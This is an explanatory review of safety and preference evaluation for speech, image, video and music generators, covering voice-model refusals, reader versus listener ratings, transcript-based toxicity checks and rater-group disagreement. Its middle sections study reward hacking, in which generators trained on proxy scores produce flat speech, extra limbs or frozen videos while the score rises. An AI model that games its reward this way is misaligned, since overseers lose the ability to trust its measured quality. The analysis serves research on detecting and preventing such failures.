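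These results provide little evidence about whether safety carries over from text, because OpenAI did not include a typed version of the prompts. The tests also allowed GPT-Live to pass complicated work to OpenAI's flagship models, whose own safety training then shapes the result. This is a good way to bring text safety into a voice product, but it does not show that the speech model itself learned from text to refuse.

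For the real users' prompts, OpenAI describes transcribing the audio, generating the model's response and then scoring it. This description does not make clear whether GPT-Live received the recordings or only the transcripts. If it received only the transcripts, the more realistic set of prompts was the one that left out the user's tone of voice.

OpenAI has since issued a separate system card for GPT-Live-1.1, so the July figures describe an earlier version of the product.

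A developer could test whether refusals carry over from text to speech by giving two copies of a model the same text safety training and adding spoken examples for only one. Both copies would then receive the same requests as typed text, clean speech and real recordings with noise and a range of voices. If the copy trained only on text refused the spoken requests as reliably as the other, the text training would explain its refusals.

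### Risks that depend on the sound

A model that is excellent at refusing unsafe typed requests can still respond badly to spoken ones, because the right answer can depend on the speaker's voice as well as the words. If a child asks a voice assistant how to mix two cleaning products, the words could have come from an adult who wants to know what to avoid. Only the child's voice indicates that the assistant should answer more cautiously.

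*VoxSafeBench* tested requests of this kind, in which the risk depends on who is speaking, how they speak or where they are. For comparison, the researchers also wrote the missing cue into a transcript. Responses to these transcripts were safe on almost every item, but models that had to get the cue from the audio did far worse, whatever the cue. The models seem to have learned the right behaviour from text training but fail to apply it when the cue is in the sound.

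Models sometimes miss the cue, but they can also hear it and do nothing. In a privacy test, GPT-4o Audio detected other people talking in the background 57.5% of the time but responded appropriately in only 8.3% of cases. Gemini 3 Pro detected them 91.5% of the time and responded appropriately in 94.3% of cases, which shows that the problem can be solved. A developer could also work around it by having another program describe the sound in words, but this would work only for cues that somebody had thought to describe.

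Speech also allows requests that have no real equivalent in text. A user can play a recording and ask who is speaking, or how intelligent the speaker sounds. OpenAI trained GPT-4o to refuse to identify people by their voices, unless the content of the recording reveals who they are or the words are a famous quotation. An early version refused 83% of the identification requests it should have refused, and the released version refused 98%. The model was also supposed to refuse to guess at traits such as intelligence, but to answer cautiously about an accent, which a listener can hear. Correct behaviour on questions about personal traits rose from 60% to 84%. The early versions often behaved correctly, but text training had clearly not been enough.

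GPT-Live's testers began with versions that had no safety training, to get a baseline. Those versions already handled voice cloning and impersonation within policy, while sexual content, emotional reliance and self-harm became priorities for further work.

Some harms may be worse in speech than in text. OpenAI restricted erotic and violent speech from GPT-4o because it might be more evocative than the same words in writing. Testers also worried that false claims would be more persuasive in an emotive voice. OpenAI's evidence on political persuasion didn't support this. In a study with more than 3,800 participants, GPT-4o's audio clips shifted opinions 78% as much as clips made by people, and its spoken conversations 65% as much as conversations with people. OpenAI rated the voice as a low persuasion risk and the text as medium, but it used different studies for the two, so the ratings don't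 directly compare the same argument read and heard.

### Do listeners prefer what readers prefer?

People have compared far more written answers than spoken ones, so developers often have a speech engine read a text dataset aloud and train speech models on the recordings. This assumes that data suited to text also suit speech. Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) tested part of that assumption in *Same Words, Different Judgments*.

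The team took 100 prompts from PRISM, a collection of real conversations between people and language models. Each prompt came with two answers. About half of the 94 participants, all in the United States, read the answers, and the others heard a speech engine read them in a neutral voice. Both groups read the earlier conversation as text, received the two answers one after the other, and rated each from 1 to 100 on a slider that hid the number. They then said which they preferred or declared a tie.

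For each prompt, the team averaged about nine ratings per answer and checked which answer scored higher. Readers and listeners preferred the same answer on 53 of the 100 prompts, compared with about 50 expected by chance.

One possible explanation is that the ratings were too noisy for any two groups to agree. The team therefore measured the reliability of the ratings, which is the share of their variation that comes from real differences between the answers rather than from the raters or chance.

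| | Readers | Listeners |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability of the averaged ratings | 0.738 (8.9 raters) | 0.806 (9.2 raters) |
| Reliability of a single rater | 0.241 | 0.312 |
| Average gap between the two ratings when a rater chose a winner | 41.7 points | 27.9 points |
| Average time for each pair | 79 seconds | 136 seconds |

The first two rows are connected by a standard formula. If one rater has reliability $r$, the average of $k$ raters has reliability

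$$R_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad r = \frac{R_k}{k - (k-1)\,R_k}.$$

For the listeners, $r$ is 0.806 / (9.2 − 8.2 × 0.806), or 0.31. The reliability of about 0.80 is high only because it comes from averaging over nine people. More than two thirds of the variation in one listener's ratings has nothing to do with the answers. Averaging four listeners would give a reliability of 0.64, and reaching 0.90 would take about 20. Many preference datasets have only one label per pair. Those labels are somewhat more reliable than 0.31 suggests, because a generous rater scores both answers higher, which cancels out in a comparison.

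The differences in reliability between readers and listeners could be due to chance. So listeners were not simply worse at the task.

The reliabilities also give a rough idea of how often the two groups should have agreed. If readers and listeners had identical underlying preferences, and if comparisons were as reliable as ratings, the two sets of averages would have a correlation $\rho$ of $\sqrt{0.806 \times 0.738}$, or 0.77. For values that follow a bell curve, the same answer would then win in both groups with probability

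$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi} \approx 78\%.$$

With 100 prompts, an observed 53% is compatible with a true rate of about 43% to 63%, well short of 78%. Even 78% is a high estimate, because the difference between two ratings is usually less reliable than the ratings themselves. But noise alone would lower the expected agreement to 63% only if the correlation were about half as high, so some of the disagreement is probably real.

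Broukhim and colleagues found that both listeners and readers gave longer answers higher ratings, but the effect was about 40% stronger for readers, perhaps because listeners can't skim or see how long an answer is. In their comments, listeners more often used the words "user" and "help", and readers more often wrote about "detail". Listeners also chose winners by smaller rating gaps, so a developer who discards every pair with a gap below a cutoff that suits text will throw away many real preferences in audio.

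The effect depended on the prompt, with no general shift towards one kind of answer that a developer could correct for. When a prompt made sense only with the previous turn, the favourite answer changed between text and audio 68% of the time, compared with 35% for prompts that stood alone. Noise alone would change it about half the time, so listeners may really have wanted something different in the middle of a conversation, but only 40 prompts depended on the previous turn.

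A preference label for speech evidently depends on the voice as well as the words. In a follow-up with 30 of the prompts, the team had other speech engines read the same answers. With the most expressive voice, the rating gap between the winning and losing answers grew, and the difference between listeners and readers shrank by about 61%. That voice was also faster and belonged to a different speaker, so its expressiveness may not be the only cause.

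Broukhim and colleagues removed anything offensive, discriminatory or distressing from their study and left out cases where a model should refuse. They warn against applying the results to safety-critical training. Readers and listeners may well agree more about harm than about helpfulness, since instructions for a bomb are dangerous in any voice. In the study, agreement rose when both groups had strong preferences. The results are good grounds for not reusing text labels about which answer is more helpful or pleasant to hear, but they don't show whether labels about harm carry over to speech.

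To settle the question, researchers would need to repeat the experiment with harmful and borderline answers, using at least two separate panels of readers and two of listeners. Comparing the two listener panels would show how much of the disagreement between readers and listeners is noise. The researchers could then train one speech generator on the readers' labels and another on the listeners', and ask new listeners which behaves better.

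### What a transcript leaves out

OpenAI acknowledged that the transcripts it used to score GPT-4o's refusals would miss sound effects, background noise or a reply in the wrong voice. The tutor's two recordings show that a transcript is not always enough, so the useful question is how often, and in which situations, scores based on transcripts are wrong.

Speech translation is a good place to start because the original recording shows what the output should contain. In 2023, Meta released Seamless, a family of models that translate speech and text between many languages. Its researchers measured "added toxicity", which is toxic content that appears in the translation but not in the source. A slur in the translation of "I missed the bus" would count, but a correctly translated slur that the speaker used would not.

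The basic method used lists of toxic words in each language. A speech recogniser transcribed the spoken translation, and a program searched the source and the transcript for listed words. A translation counted as adding toxicity if only the transcript contained one. Meta could then have the model translate the sentence again with that word prohibited.

A word list needs few resources, covers many languages and is easy to inspect, but it has the usual faults of filters that match individual words. The speech recogniser also makes mistakes. If it transcribes a toxic word correctly 90% of the time and the list contains 70% of such words, the program finds only 63% of toxic words.

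These misses also distort a measure of added toxicity. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 recordings contain a toxic word, and a model translates all 1,000 faithfully. If the program finds 63% of toxic words in each language, and its misses in the two languages are unrelated, it will miss the word in the source but find it in the translation in 0.37 × 0.63, or 23%, of cases. It would report about 230 cases of added toxicity that never happened. If the model also added a toxic word to 100 other translations, the program would find 63 of them, so most of its reports would be wrong.

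In 2024, Meta researchers published MuTox, a set of recordings in many languages that people had labelled as toxic or not, and a classifier trained on it. The classifier takes audio as input, so it needs no transcript or word list, and it was considerably more accurate than the lists.

But a classifier that takes in audio does not necessarily detect tone. MuTox first converts a recording into a vector with SONAR, an encoder that Meta trained to place speech close to text with the same meaning. This design lets the classifier work across many languages, but it also tends to make the encoder discard anything the text doesn't express. The tutor's kind and contemptuous recordings would probably get similar vectors and therefore similar scores.

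The idea of added toxicity could still be extended to tone. A translation of the tutor's kind sentence could have the right words but a contemptuous delivery, and a judge that compared it with the source recording could label this added contempt. Ordinary conversation has no source recording, so a judge has to decide what tone suits the situation.

*Probing Warmth-Mediated Harm in Speech-Enabled LLMs for Mental-Health Conversations* (2026) looked for the same gap in conversations much like the helpline caller's. When users sought emotional closeness from the model, the words of its reply often suggested places to get help or avoided committing to a relationship. Someone auditing only the transcript would have rated such a reply safe. But the voice also became softer, lower and faster, and listeners noticed. The text and audio versions differed mainly in conversations about self-harm and suicide,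 and not in those about bereavement.

When a model says words that keep a distance in an intimate voice, the voice could encourage the dependence that the words were meant to discourage. The result doesn't show that anyone was harmed, and a soft voice may be just what a frightened caller needs. A developer couldn't tell from transcripts whether the voice was comforting callers or making them dependent. Emotional reliance was also one of the areas in which GPT-Live-1 failed to improve when tested on real users' prompts, although OpenAI's tests measure something different.

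General audio models are not yet a good replacement for transcript checks. *AudioGuard* (2026) tested two of them, Audio Flamingo 3 and GPT-Audio, as safety checkers on audio alone. Their accuracy ranged from 10% to 45%, depending on the model and the kind of audio. Scores that low partly reflect the make-up of the test, since guessing would score about 50% on an even mix of safe and unsafe clips. For now, a transcript check works better for harmful words, and developers need people or a specially trained model to catch harm that isn't in the words.

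To measure what transcripts miss, a developer could have one group of people judge a set of replies from the transcripts and another group judge the same replies from the recordings. The developer would then count the replies that the readers pass and the listeners reject, since a transcript check would have let these through. A random sample of everyday conversations would probably contain few of them. If they are concentrated in conversations about suicide, the developer would have to include many more of those conversations than a random sample would contain.

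## What happens when a substitute score is optimised hard?

A check based only on the transcript of generated speech can miss a contemptuous tone. This does limited damage while a developer uses the check only to measure a generator. Training on its score is riskier because each update makes high-scoring outputs more likely, including those that score well only because the check missed something. Over-optimisation begins when further training on the substitute score lowers the quality the score is meant to measure. Many papers call this reward hacking.

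Researchers disagree about how far good engineering can prevent this problem. Some think a proxy is safe to optimise if the reward model is accurate enough and the generator stays close to its starting version. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, describe limiting that distance as the consensus recipe for language models. Others think every proxy leaves something out and hard enough optimisation will exploit the omission, so a better reward model only delays the problem.

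### The curve measured in text

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, couldn't afford to ask people about every stage of training, so they let a large reward model play the part of the human raters. It labelled pairs of answers, smaller reward models learned from the labels, and a language model trained on the smaller models' scores. The large model's score, which they treated as the true reward, rose at first and then fell. For reinforcement learning, it followed the curve

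$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}(p_\theta \,\Vert\, p_{\text{ref}})},$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL distance from the starting model, and $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model.

In an invented case with $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, the true reward is 1.0 at $d = 1$, peaks at about 1.4 near $d = 2.7$, and returns to zero near $d = 7.4$. By $d = 10$ it is −1.5, which means the model is worse than before training. The score used for training can keep rising throughout, so a developer who watches only that score gets no warning.

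The peak lies at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models had a smaller $b$ and about the same $a$. Halving $b$ in the invented case moves the peak from 2.7 to about 20 and raises the true reward there from 1.4 to 5.0. This is a strong argument for better reward models, but the curve still turns down eventually for any $b$ above zero.

Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve describes it in DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgements in place of the true reward.

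More labels help, but slowly. According to Aouad and colleagues, the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M,\; K)},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons behind the reward model and $K$ is the KL distance the developer allows. Going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\ln M$ from 8.0 to 12.6, which increases the largest possible gain by only about 25%. The formula also implies that allowing a distance much greater than $\ln M$ brings risk without benefit. It fitted their experiments closely, with up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter model.

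Both experiments used a model to supply the "true" reward, so they measure only the gap between a reward model and its labels. Gao and colleagues point out that there is a second gap, between the labels and what people want. For a tutor's tone of voice, the second gap may well be larger.

### A speech generator that became clearer and flatter

Shin, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *No Verifiable Reward for Prosody*, built a speech generator for Korean call centres. They trained an open token-predicting model on 36,000 hours of Korean speech, then on 18 hours of one woman talking to customers. Next they applied GRPO, the method behind Flow-GRPO, with a reward based on two automatic measures. One was the character error rate $c$, which works like word error rate but counts characters. The other was $\ell$, the average negative log-likelihood per token, which is lower when the speech recogniser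 finds the recording easier to transcribe. The reward combined them as

$$U_c = 1 - \tanh(\tau_c\, c), \qquad U_\ell = e^{-\ell/\tau_\ell}, \qquad R = \frac{1}{0.6/U_c + 0.4/U_\ell},$$

where $\tau_c$ and $\tau_\ell$ set how quickly each part falls. This kind of average punishes a weak part. If $U_c$ is 0.9 and $U_\ell$ is 0.3, the reward is 0.50, whereas an ordinary weighted average would give 0.66. Nothing in it measures pitch or phrasing, so a monotone reading can score very well.

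As an alternative, the team ran three rounds of DPO. For each round, they collected 200 new pairs of clips from the latest version of the generator and had people compare them.

To compare the results, 27 people cast 596 votes on which of two clips sounded more natural in pitch and flow. The team turned the votes into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players.

| Version | Character error rate | Elo rating from listeners |
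|---|---|---|
| Starting generator | 2.90% | 1150.1 |
| GRPO on the two transcription measures | 2.20% | 753.7 |
| GRPO with speaker similarity added | 42.63% | 878.7 |
| DPO on human pairs, round 1 | 5.80% | 1096.5 |
| DPO on human pairs, round 2 | 3.60% | 1190.1 |
| DPO on human pairs, round 3 | 3.30% | 1064.2 |

Training with GRPO cut errors by about a quarter but made the prosody much worse, which a team tracking only error rates would have missed. Pitch varied less than before, and on the usual Elo scale the new version would win only about 9% of comparisons with the generator it started from.

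Adding speaker similarity to the reward made training unstable. The generator often failed to stop at the end of a sentence, which helps explain the error rate of 42.63%. Listeners still rated this version above the monotone one, but they judged only pitch and flow.

Shin and colleagues conclude that human preferences are the practical way to train prosody when no automatic reward for it exists. The automatic reward clearly did damage, but the benefit of the human pairs is much less certain. Rounds 1 and 3 rated below the untouched generator, and Round 2's lead of 40 points corresponds to winning about 56% of the time. If the votes were spread evenly over the nine rated systems, each took part in about 130 comparisons, which is too few to distinguish 56% from 50%.

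The comparison also varies both the training method and the amount of data. GRPO trained on 1.6 million text prompts and DPO on 600 pairs in total, so a GRPO run stopped much earlier might have kept its prosody too.

Other speech studies found similar trade-offs. *Evaluating and Rewarding LALMs for Expressive Role-Play TTS via Mean Continuation Log-Probability* (2026) reports that rewarding only accurate words typically gives flat speech, while pushing too hard on style often damages the content. *RRPO* (2025) tested a generator trained on an emotion reward. Listeners rated its emotion well but found it much less natural than before that training, apparently because it had learned to add faint acoustic artifacts that the reward model scored as emotion. With a more robust reward model, the generator was rated above the other systems on both emotion and naturalness. This is good evidence for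 the optimists, at least for the amount of training in that study.

Automatic scores don't always mislead. *Aligning Generative Speech Enhancement with Perceptual Feedback* (2025) used an automatic perceptual score to train a model that cleans up noisy recordings, and 20 listeners strongly preferred the results. The noisy recording already contains the speaker's prosody, so the model may have less room to flatten it.

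### Extra limbs and frozen videos

Image generators can exploit a reward in ways that are easy to see. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained an open generator, Janus-Pro, on several common rewards, including HPS, a forerunner of HPSv3. As training went on, the HPS score rose while the pictures became garish and showed distorted rackets, duplicated limbs and, in one case, a human body with a bear's head.

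The team then tested whether the rewards could detect such faults. They collected 202 pairs of images, each with one image that people had labelled clean and one labelled as having visible artifacts. HPS scored the clean image higher in 108 pairs, about as often as chance would, so a generator trained on HPS is penalised very little for drawing a third arm. A widely used aesthetic score rated the clean image higher in only 84 pairs. ImageReward was the best of the existing rewards, with 133 correct and seven ties.

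How much harm this does depends on the starting generator. Training the larger Janus-Pro on HPS raised GPT-4o's beauty rating of the pictures from 0.55 to 0.65 but lowered its realism rating from 0.55 to 0.47. Both ratings rose for the smaller Janus-Pro, perhaps because its pictures had been so poor that almost any training on appearance helped.

Optimising a reward can go wrong even when what it measures has a right answer. *GDRO* (2026) describes a generator that reached a perfect score for legible lettering by letting the text dominate the picture, which lost detail and followed the rest of the prompt less closely. In an example from *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026), a generator trained on HPSv3 was prompted for a chef's hat hidden behind a snowball. It added a person who was not in the prompt and still scored highly.

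Su, Han and colleagues (2026), in *CoRe*, followed a video generator as it trained against a fixed reward model:

| Training step | Reward | Motion | Image quality | Consistency of the subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.636 | 68.1 | 67.9 | 96.4 |
| 500 | 0.673 | 54.2 | 67.1 | 97.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.742 | 27.8 | 64.2 | 97.6 |

Motion in the generated videos fell by more than half. One of the three independent measures nevertheless improved, because a subject that hardly moves is easy to keep consistent. All three measures are automatic, so the table doesn't include viewers' opinions, but such a large loss of motion would be hard to miss. By step 500, the reward model also scored generated videos above real ones.

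In this run, the generator also kept training on real videos, which restrained the optimisation. Without that training, the videos began to blur around step 15 and had collapsed by step 100. The reward model scored unfinished videos in compressed form and passed its gradients straight to the generator, which probably let the generator exploit the reward model's mistakes more quickly.

The choice of reward strongly affects how video quality changes over a long training run. *Diffusion-DRF* (2026) tracked an independent quality score while training a video generator on different rewards. With PickScore, the score soon fell far below its starting level. With VideoAlign, a reward model made for video, it rose and then gradually declined. It held up better when the reward came from a general judge model that answered several questions about each video.

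### Music that people liked more

The music study *MR-FlowDPO* had a better result. It trained on pairs of clips in which the winner beat the other on three automatic scores, for match with the text, production quality and musical consistency. Each matchup was then tested on 100 pairs of clips, with five raters comparing each pair. The figures below are the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses, with 95% intervals.

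| Trained version and its opponent | Overall | Sound quality | Musicality | Match with the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger version against its own starting generator | +16.7 ± 10.0 | +43.3 ± 10.5 | +17.0 ± 10.3 | +1.9 ± 9.3 |
| Smaller version against its own starting generator | +25.0 ± 12.0 | +12.5 ± 12.4 | +20.4 ± 12.3 | +24.1 ± 11.6 |
| Smaller version against MusicGen, another generator | +2.2 ± 11.7 | +17.1 ± 10.3 | +2.7 ± 11.3 | −2.9 ± 10.2 |

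People preferred both trained versions to their starting generators, but only the smaller one clearly improved at following the text. The paper's explanation, that the larger generator was already good at this, is plausible. The larger generator's CLAP score for matching the text, one of the scores used to choose the training pairs, fell slightly after training, from 0.29 to 0.27 on a public test set.

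This shows that a rise in overall preference can hide a lack of progress on one part of the goal. It isn't over-optimisation, since no quality that the raters judged got clearly worse. The Fréchet audio distance would have been a poor guide here, because it worsened from 4.96 to 11.26 for the larger version even though listeners preferred the result.

The researchers also noticed that very high musical-consistency scores tended to go with silence and noise, so they set a maximum score when choosing pairs. Simply maximising the score might have led to a generator that produced silence.

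### How well the remedies work

The KL penalty is the standard restraint, but the evidence on whether it helps conflicts. In Flow-GRPO, the penalty preserved image quality at the same score on GenEval, which tests objects and counts. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) found that an adaptive version kept rewards high with fewer blank white backgrounds. But Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, report that image generators trained with and without the penalty showed similar faults once they reached similar rewards. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty only acted like stopping training earlier, although they warned that this might depend on their settings.

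Part of the explanation may be that, under the penalty, the best possible generator changes the odds between two outputs only when their rewards differ. Suppose two pictures for the same prompt both show four giraffes, one on a savannah and the other on a blank background. GenEval gives them the same reward, so the odds between them stay as they were before training. But if a reward model scores the blank background higher and $\beta$ is small, training can shift the odds heavily towards it. The penalty therefore helps preserve qualities that don't affect the reward, but is much weaker against faults that raise it. This can't be the full explanation, because Liang and colleagues report missing backgrounds with rewards such as GenEval.

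A penalty can also be applied selectively. *GARDO* (2025) found that penalising roughly the 10% of samples with the most uncertain rewards was enough to prevent exploitation. This lets the generator improve faster where the reward is reliable. However, it depends on a good uncertainty estimate, and several reward models can give a sample similar scores while all failing to penalise the same extra limb.

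Early stopping depends on the developer knowing when to stop. They can't judge this from the number of steps, since one run's videos began to blur after 15 steps, while the HPS-trained image generator's scores began to collapse only after about 1,200. They can't judge it from the reward either, so someone has to measure quality another way, which for tone of voice means asking listeners.

Fresh human labels should help because they cover the outputs that the generator has recently learned to make. Gao and colleagues worked out what their curve implies if a developer covers the same total distance in $k$ equal rounds and trains a new reward model for each:

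$$R_k(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d + b \ln k).$$

In the invented example, a single round to $d = 7.4$ leaves the true reward at zero, while splitting the same distance into four equal rounds raises it to about 5.1. This assumes that $a$ and $b$ stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, and neither assumption was tested. The Korean speech study found no such steady gain over its three rounds of human preference pairs.

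Su and colleagues refitted their reward model before each generator update, without new human labels, to rank good real videos above both poor real ones and the generator's latest output. Refitting alone also failed, and in one run the motion score fell to 16.7 by step 450. Their full method also keeps the generator's videos close to real ones and stops rewarding the generator once its videos score as high as the real ones. It raised the motion score from 68.1 to 86.7, but image quality fell to 64.4.

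Using several rewards together is now common practice. *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* (2026) describes a speech system trained with rewards for correct content, duration, variety and prosody, plus a KL penalty. Its developers left dialects and style instructions out of the first phase of training because the basic reward didn't measure them. For images, Liang and colleagues found that adding a human-preference reward to GenEval brought back richer scenes and delayed the shortcuts. The shortcuts could still return with enough training, so Liang and colleagues also recommend early stopping.

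Hong and colleagues also found that combining HPS with an object detector helped only partly, since neither penalises a distorted limb. They tuned a judge model's instructions on about 200 images labelled for artifacts. The new reward scored the clean image higher in 161 of the 202 pairs, and adding it to training improved GPT-4o's realism ratings for every combination they tried. A small reward aimed at a known fault can therefore help more than another general one, but only once someone has noticed the fault.

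Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Metric Preference Alignment for Generative Speech Restoration*, applied a stricter rule to models that repair damaged recordings. They kept a pair only if one version beat the other on every measure, which covered perceived quality, signal quality, content and the speaker's voice. This gave about 80,000 pairs for DPO. Each row of the table shows one way of choosing pairs for the same model, and higher scores are better.

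| How the team chose pairs | Perceived quality | Signal quality | Content | Voice similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 4.556 | 3.294 | 0.788 | 0.894 |
| Perceived quality only | 4.810 | 3.300 | 0.785 | 0.896 |
| Voice similarity only | 4.577 | 3.285 | 0.792 | 0.901 |
| All measures agree | 4.850 | 3.331 | 0.803 | 0.904 |

Training on pairs that all the measures agreed on gave better results, even on perceived quality, than training on pairs chosen for perceived quality alone. However, using a single measure did very little harm, so this experiment is a weak test of whether agreement prevents severe over-optimisation.

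Listeners preferred the trained version more often than the original for all three models in the study, by 45.5% to 9.1%, 54.5% to 24.2% and 36.4% to 21.2%, with the rest ties. These percentages could come from as few as 33 judgements per model. If they did, only the first result is clearly better than chance. The test compared the trained models only with the originals, so it doesn't show whether people can hear the advantage of requiring agreement.

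I think requiring the measures to agree is a sensible default, because an exploit then has to work on every measure at once. But it doesn't protect against a fault that none of them detects. The tutor's contemptuous recording could score higher than the kind one on all of them if it were slightly cleaner.

### An experiment on what the reward leaves out

Most of these studies either tracked automatic scores throughout training or asked people to judge a few finished models. To settle the disagreement, researchers need people to rate outputs throughout training on qualities that the reward omits.

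They could train the tutor's voice for naturalness against two reward models, one much more accurate than the other, with and without a KL penalty. They would continue each of the four runs well past the normal stopping point and save ten versions from each. Listeners who don't know which version they are hearing would compare each one with the starting generator and say which sounds more natural and, separately, which sounds kinder to a child. About 400 votes per version on each question would measure each preference to within five percentage points. That comes to 16,000 votes on kindness, more than the 596 in the Korean study but fewer than the 99,000 pairs that raters compared for SpeechJudge.

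If kindness held steady in the runs with the better reward model long after it had fallen in the others, the case for better reward models and restraint would be much stronger. If it fell in all four runs once the naturalness score was high enough, those remedies would only delay the decline, and the developer would have to reward kindness directly.

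## Whose judgement counts, and do the tests measure it?

Listeners asked which reading sounds kinder will give conflicting answers. Some will have been distracted or pressed the wrong button. Others will have listened carefully and still disagree, because a tone that one family considers brisk may sound cold to another. Collecting more votes reduces the effect of mistakes but doesn't resolve these differences in judgement.

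Suppose rater $i$, from group $g$, gives a recording or image $x$ the score

$$y_i = q(x) + s_g(x) + e_i,$$

where $q$ is the part of the judgement that everyone shares, $s_g$ is how far the group's standard departs from it, and $e_i$ is random error. Averaging 100 raters cuts the typical error to a tenth of one rater's. The differences in standards don't shrink. They settle at $\sum_g w_g s_g$, where $w_g$ is the share of raters from group $g$, so the result depends on whom the researchers recruited.

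The surest way to tell whether people's judgements differ because of error or because of different standards is to have the same people judge the same items again some weeks later, since their standards will usually change much less than their errors. Researchers can also check whether people agree more with members of their own group than with outsiders.

### A thousand images and thirty groups

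In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) made this second comparison for image safety. Their dataset, DIVE, has 1,000 generated images, each with its prompt. The team chose 300 for possible sexual content, 250 for violence and 450 for bias. The images came from a public challenge to get generators to produce unsafe pictures from innocent-looking prompts, such as "a group of typical scientists". Five raters trained in safety policy had already judged each image.

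The main analysis covers 637 people in 30 groups of similar size, one for every combination of two genders, three age bands and five ethnic groups. Each person judged about 50 images, which gave about 32 ratings per image. They rated how harmful they found each image and how harmful they thought others would find it, from 0 (not at all) to 4 (completely).

| Raters | Average harm to self | Average harm to others |
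|---|---|---|
| Women | 1.08 | 1.33 |
| Men | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Black | 1.20 | 1.35 |
| South Asian | 1.04 | 1.36 |
| East Asian | 0.91 | 1.24 |
| Latinx | 0.90 | 1.32 |
| White | 0.77 | 1.15 |

Ratings hardly differed across the three age bands. The gap between Black and White raters was 0.43 points when they rated harm to themselves, but only 0.20 when they rated harm to others. White raters apparently knew that some images would bother other people more than the images bothered them.

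Agreement was low overall, with a reliability of 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Among Black raters aged 18 to 27, reliability was 0.33 within the group and 0.24 with everyone else. Black raters as a whole and those aged 28 to 43 also agreed significantly more with one another than with outsiders. For most other groups the difference was small or absent. Random error alone would not make people agree more with their own group, so some of the disagreement reflects group standards. But 0.33 is still low, which means that people of the same age band and ethnicity also disagree a great deal.

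To see how often this would change a verdict, Rastogi and colleagues repeatedly drew five ratings from one group and five from everyone else. Panels of Black, Latinx or South Asian raters would each probably flag 24 to 28 of the 450 bias images that a panel of other raters would pass. A developer who recruited only White raters would be unlikely to notice these images, which make up about 6% of the set.

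The team chose images that had divided the policy raters or the original submitters, so ordinary images would probably cause less disagreement. All the raters lived in the United States or the United Kingdom, spoke fluent English and had agreed to see harmful content. This excludes most of the world's population and probably many of the people most upset by such images.

The selection also affects the finding that policy raters missed many biased images that the wider pool considered harmful. In 366 of the 1,000 cases, all five policy raters had passed the image and only the submitter had objected. The dataset therefore can't show how often trained raters and the public disagree in general.

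Rastogi and colleagues tested whether a model could stand in for the missing groups by asking a small open model to rate the images as a member of each group would. Its scores had an average rank correlation of 0.23 with the group's own ratings, compared with 0.02 when the prompt named no group. But in the published examples, only the prompt that named a group explained that 0 meant safe and 4 meant very unsafe, so the improvement may have little to do with naming the group. Even a correlation of 0.23 is too low for the model to replace people.

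### Thin evidence for speech

No speech study in this section covers rater groups nearly as well as DIVE. Bell, Coria Meglioli and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias*, had three fluent annotators per language relabel 1,954 English and Spanish clips from Meta's MuTox collection. At first, all three agreed on 66% of the clips. After reviewing the majority verdicts, they flagged only 7% for discussion, and they could not reach a consensus on eight clips. Much of the initial disagreement apparently came from mistakes or from judgements the annotators were willing to change. The annotators were researchers on the same project, so they may have shared standards that other listeners don't.

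Discussion could not solve the problem of dialect. A reclaimed slur can be friendly from one speaker and abusive from another, but the guidelines told annotators not to guess who was speaking. Annotators typically marked such clips "cannot say", which Bell and colleagues warn may skew the labels for some dialects. *Modeling subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in toxic comment identification* (2023) describes earlier work on written online comments, which African American and LGBTQ raters found more toxic than a control group did.

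Studies of tone of voice suggest that culture matters less than one might expect. Mauchand and Pell (2021), in *Emotivity in the Voice*, played 320 short recordings by French and Québécois speakers to 58 listeners from the two groups. Tone of voice had the largest effect on how much a speaker seemed to be complaining, while culture had only a marginal effect. In *Processing emotional prosody in a foreign language*, German and Hebrew speakers could identify anger, fear, happiness and sadness in each other's languages without understanding the words.

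Recognising an emotion is easier than judging whether it is appropriate, though. Two listeners can agree that a teacher sounds annoyed but disagree about whether the teacher was rude. Research on politeness addresses that question more directly, but some of the studies are very small. One listed in *Rethinking the frequency code*, a review of pitch and politeness, recorded five Japanese and five English speakers. Comparable evidence for music is even harder to find. A company that sells a tutoring app in several countries would have to collect its own evidence.

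### Three ways to count the same votes

Suppose 80 people from group A and 20 from group B judge an image, and 20% of group A and 70% of group B call it unsafe. Pooling the votes gives 30% (16 votes from A and 14 from B), weighting the groups equally gives 45%, and using only the most concerned group gives 70%. A developer that blocks images rated unsafe at 50% or above would block this one only under the last method.

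Pooling treats every rater equally and makes the best use of a small sample. It is sensible when the raters resemble the product's audience. If they don't, the result depends partly on who happened to be recruited. With 20 raters from A and 80 from B, the same opinions would give 60% instead of 30%. Recruiting 10,000 people in the original proportions would cut the margin of error from about nine points to one, but 30% would still not describe either group.

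Equal weights remove this dependence on recruitment and stop a large group from outvoting a small one. But the result then depends on how the researchers draw the groups. DIVE's "South Asian" group, for example, also includes Southeast Asians. If researchers split A into two groups that each vote 20%, the average falls from 45% to 37% with the same votes.

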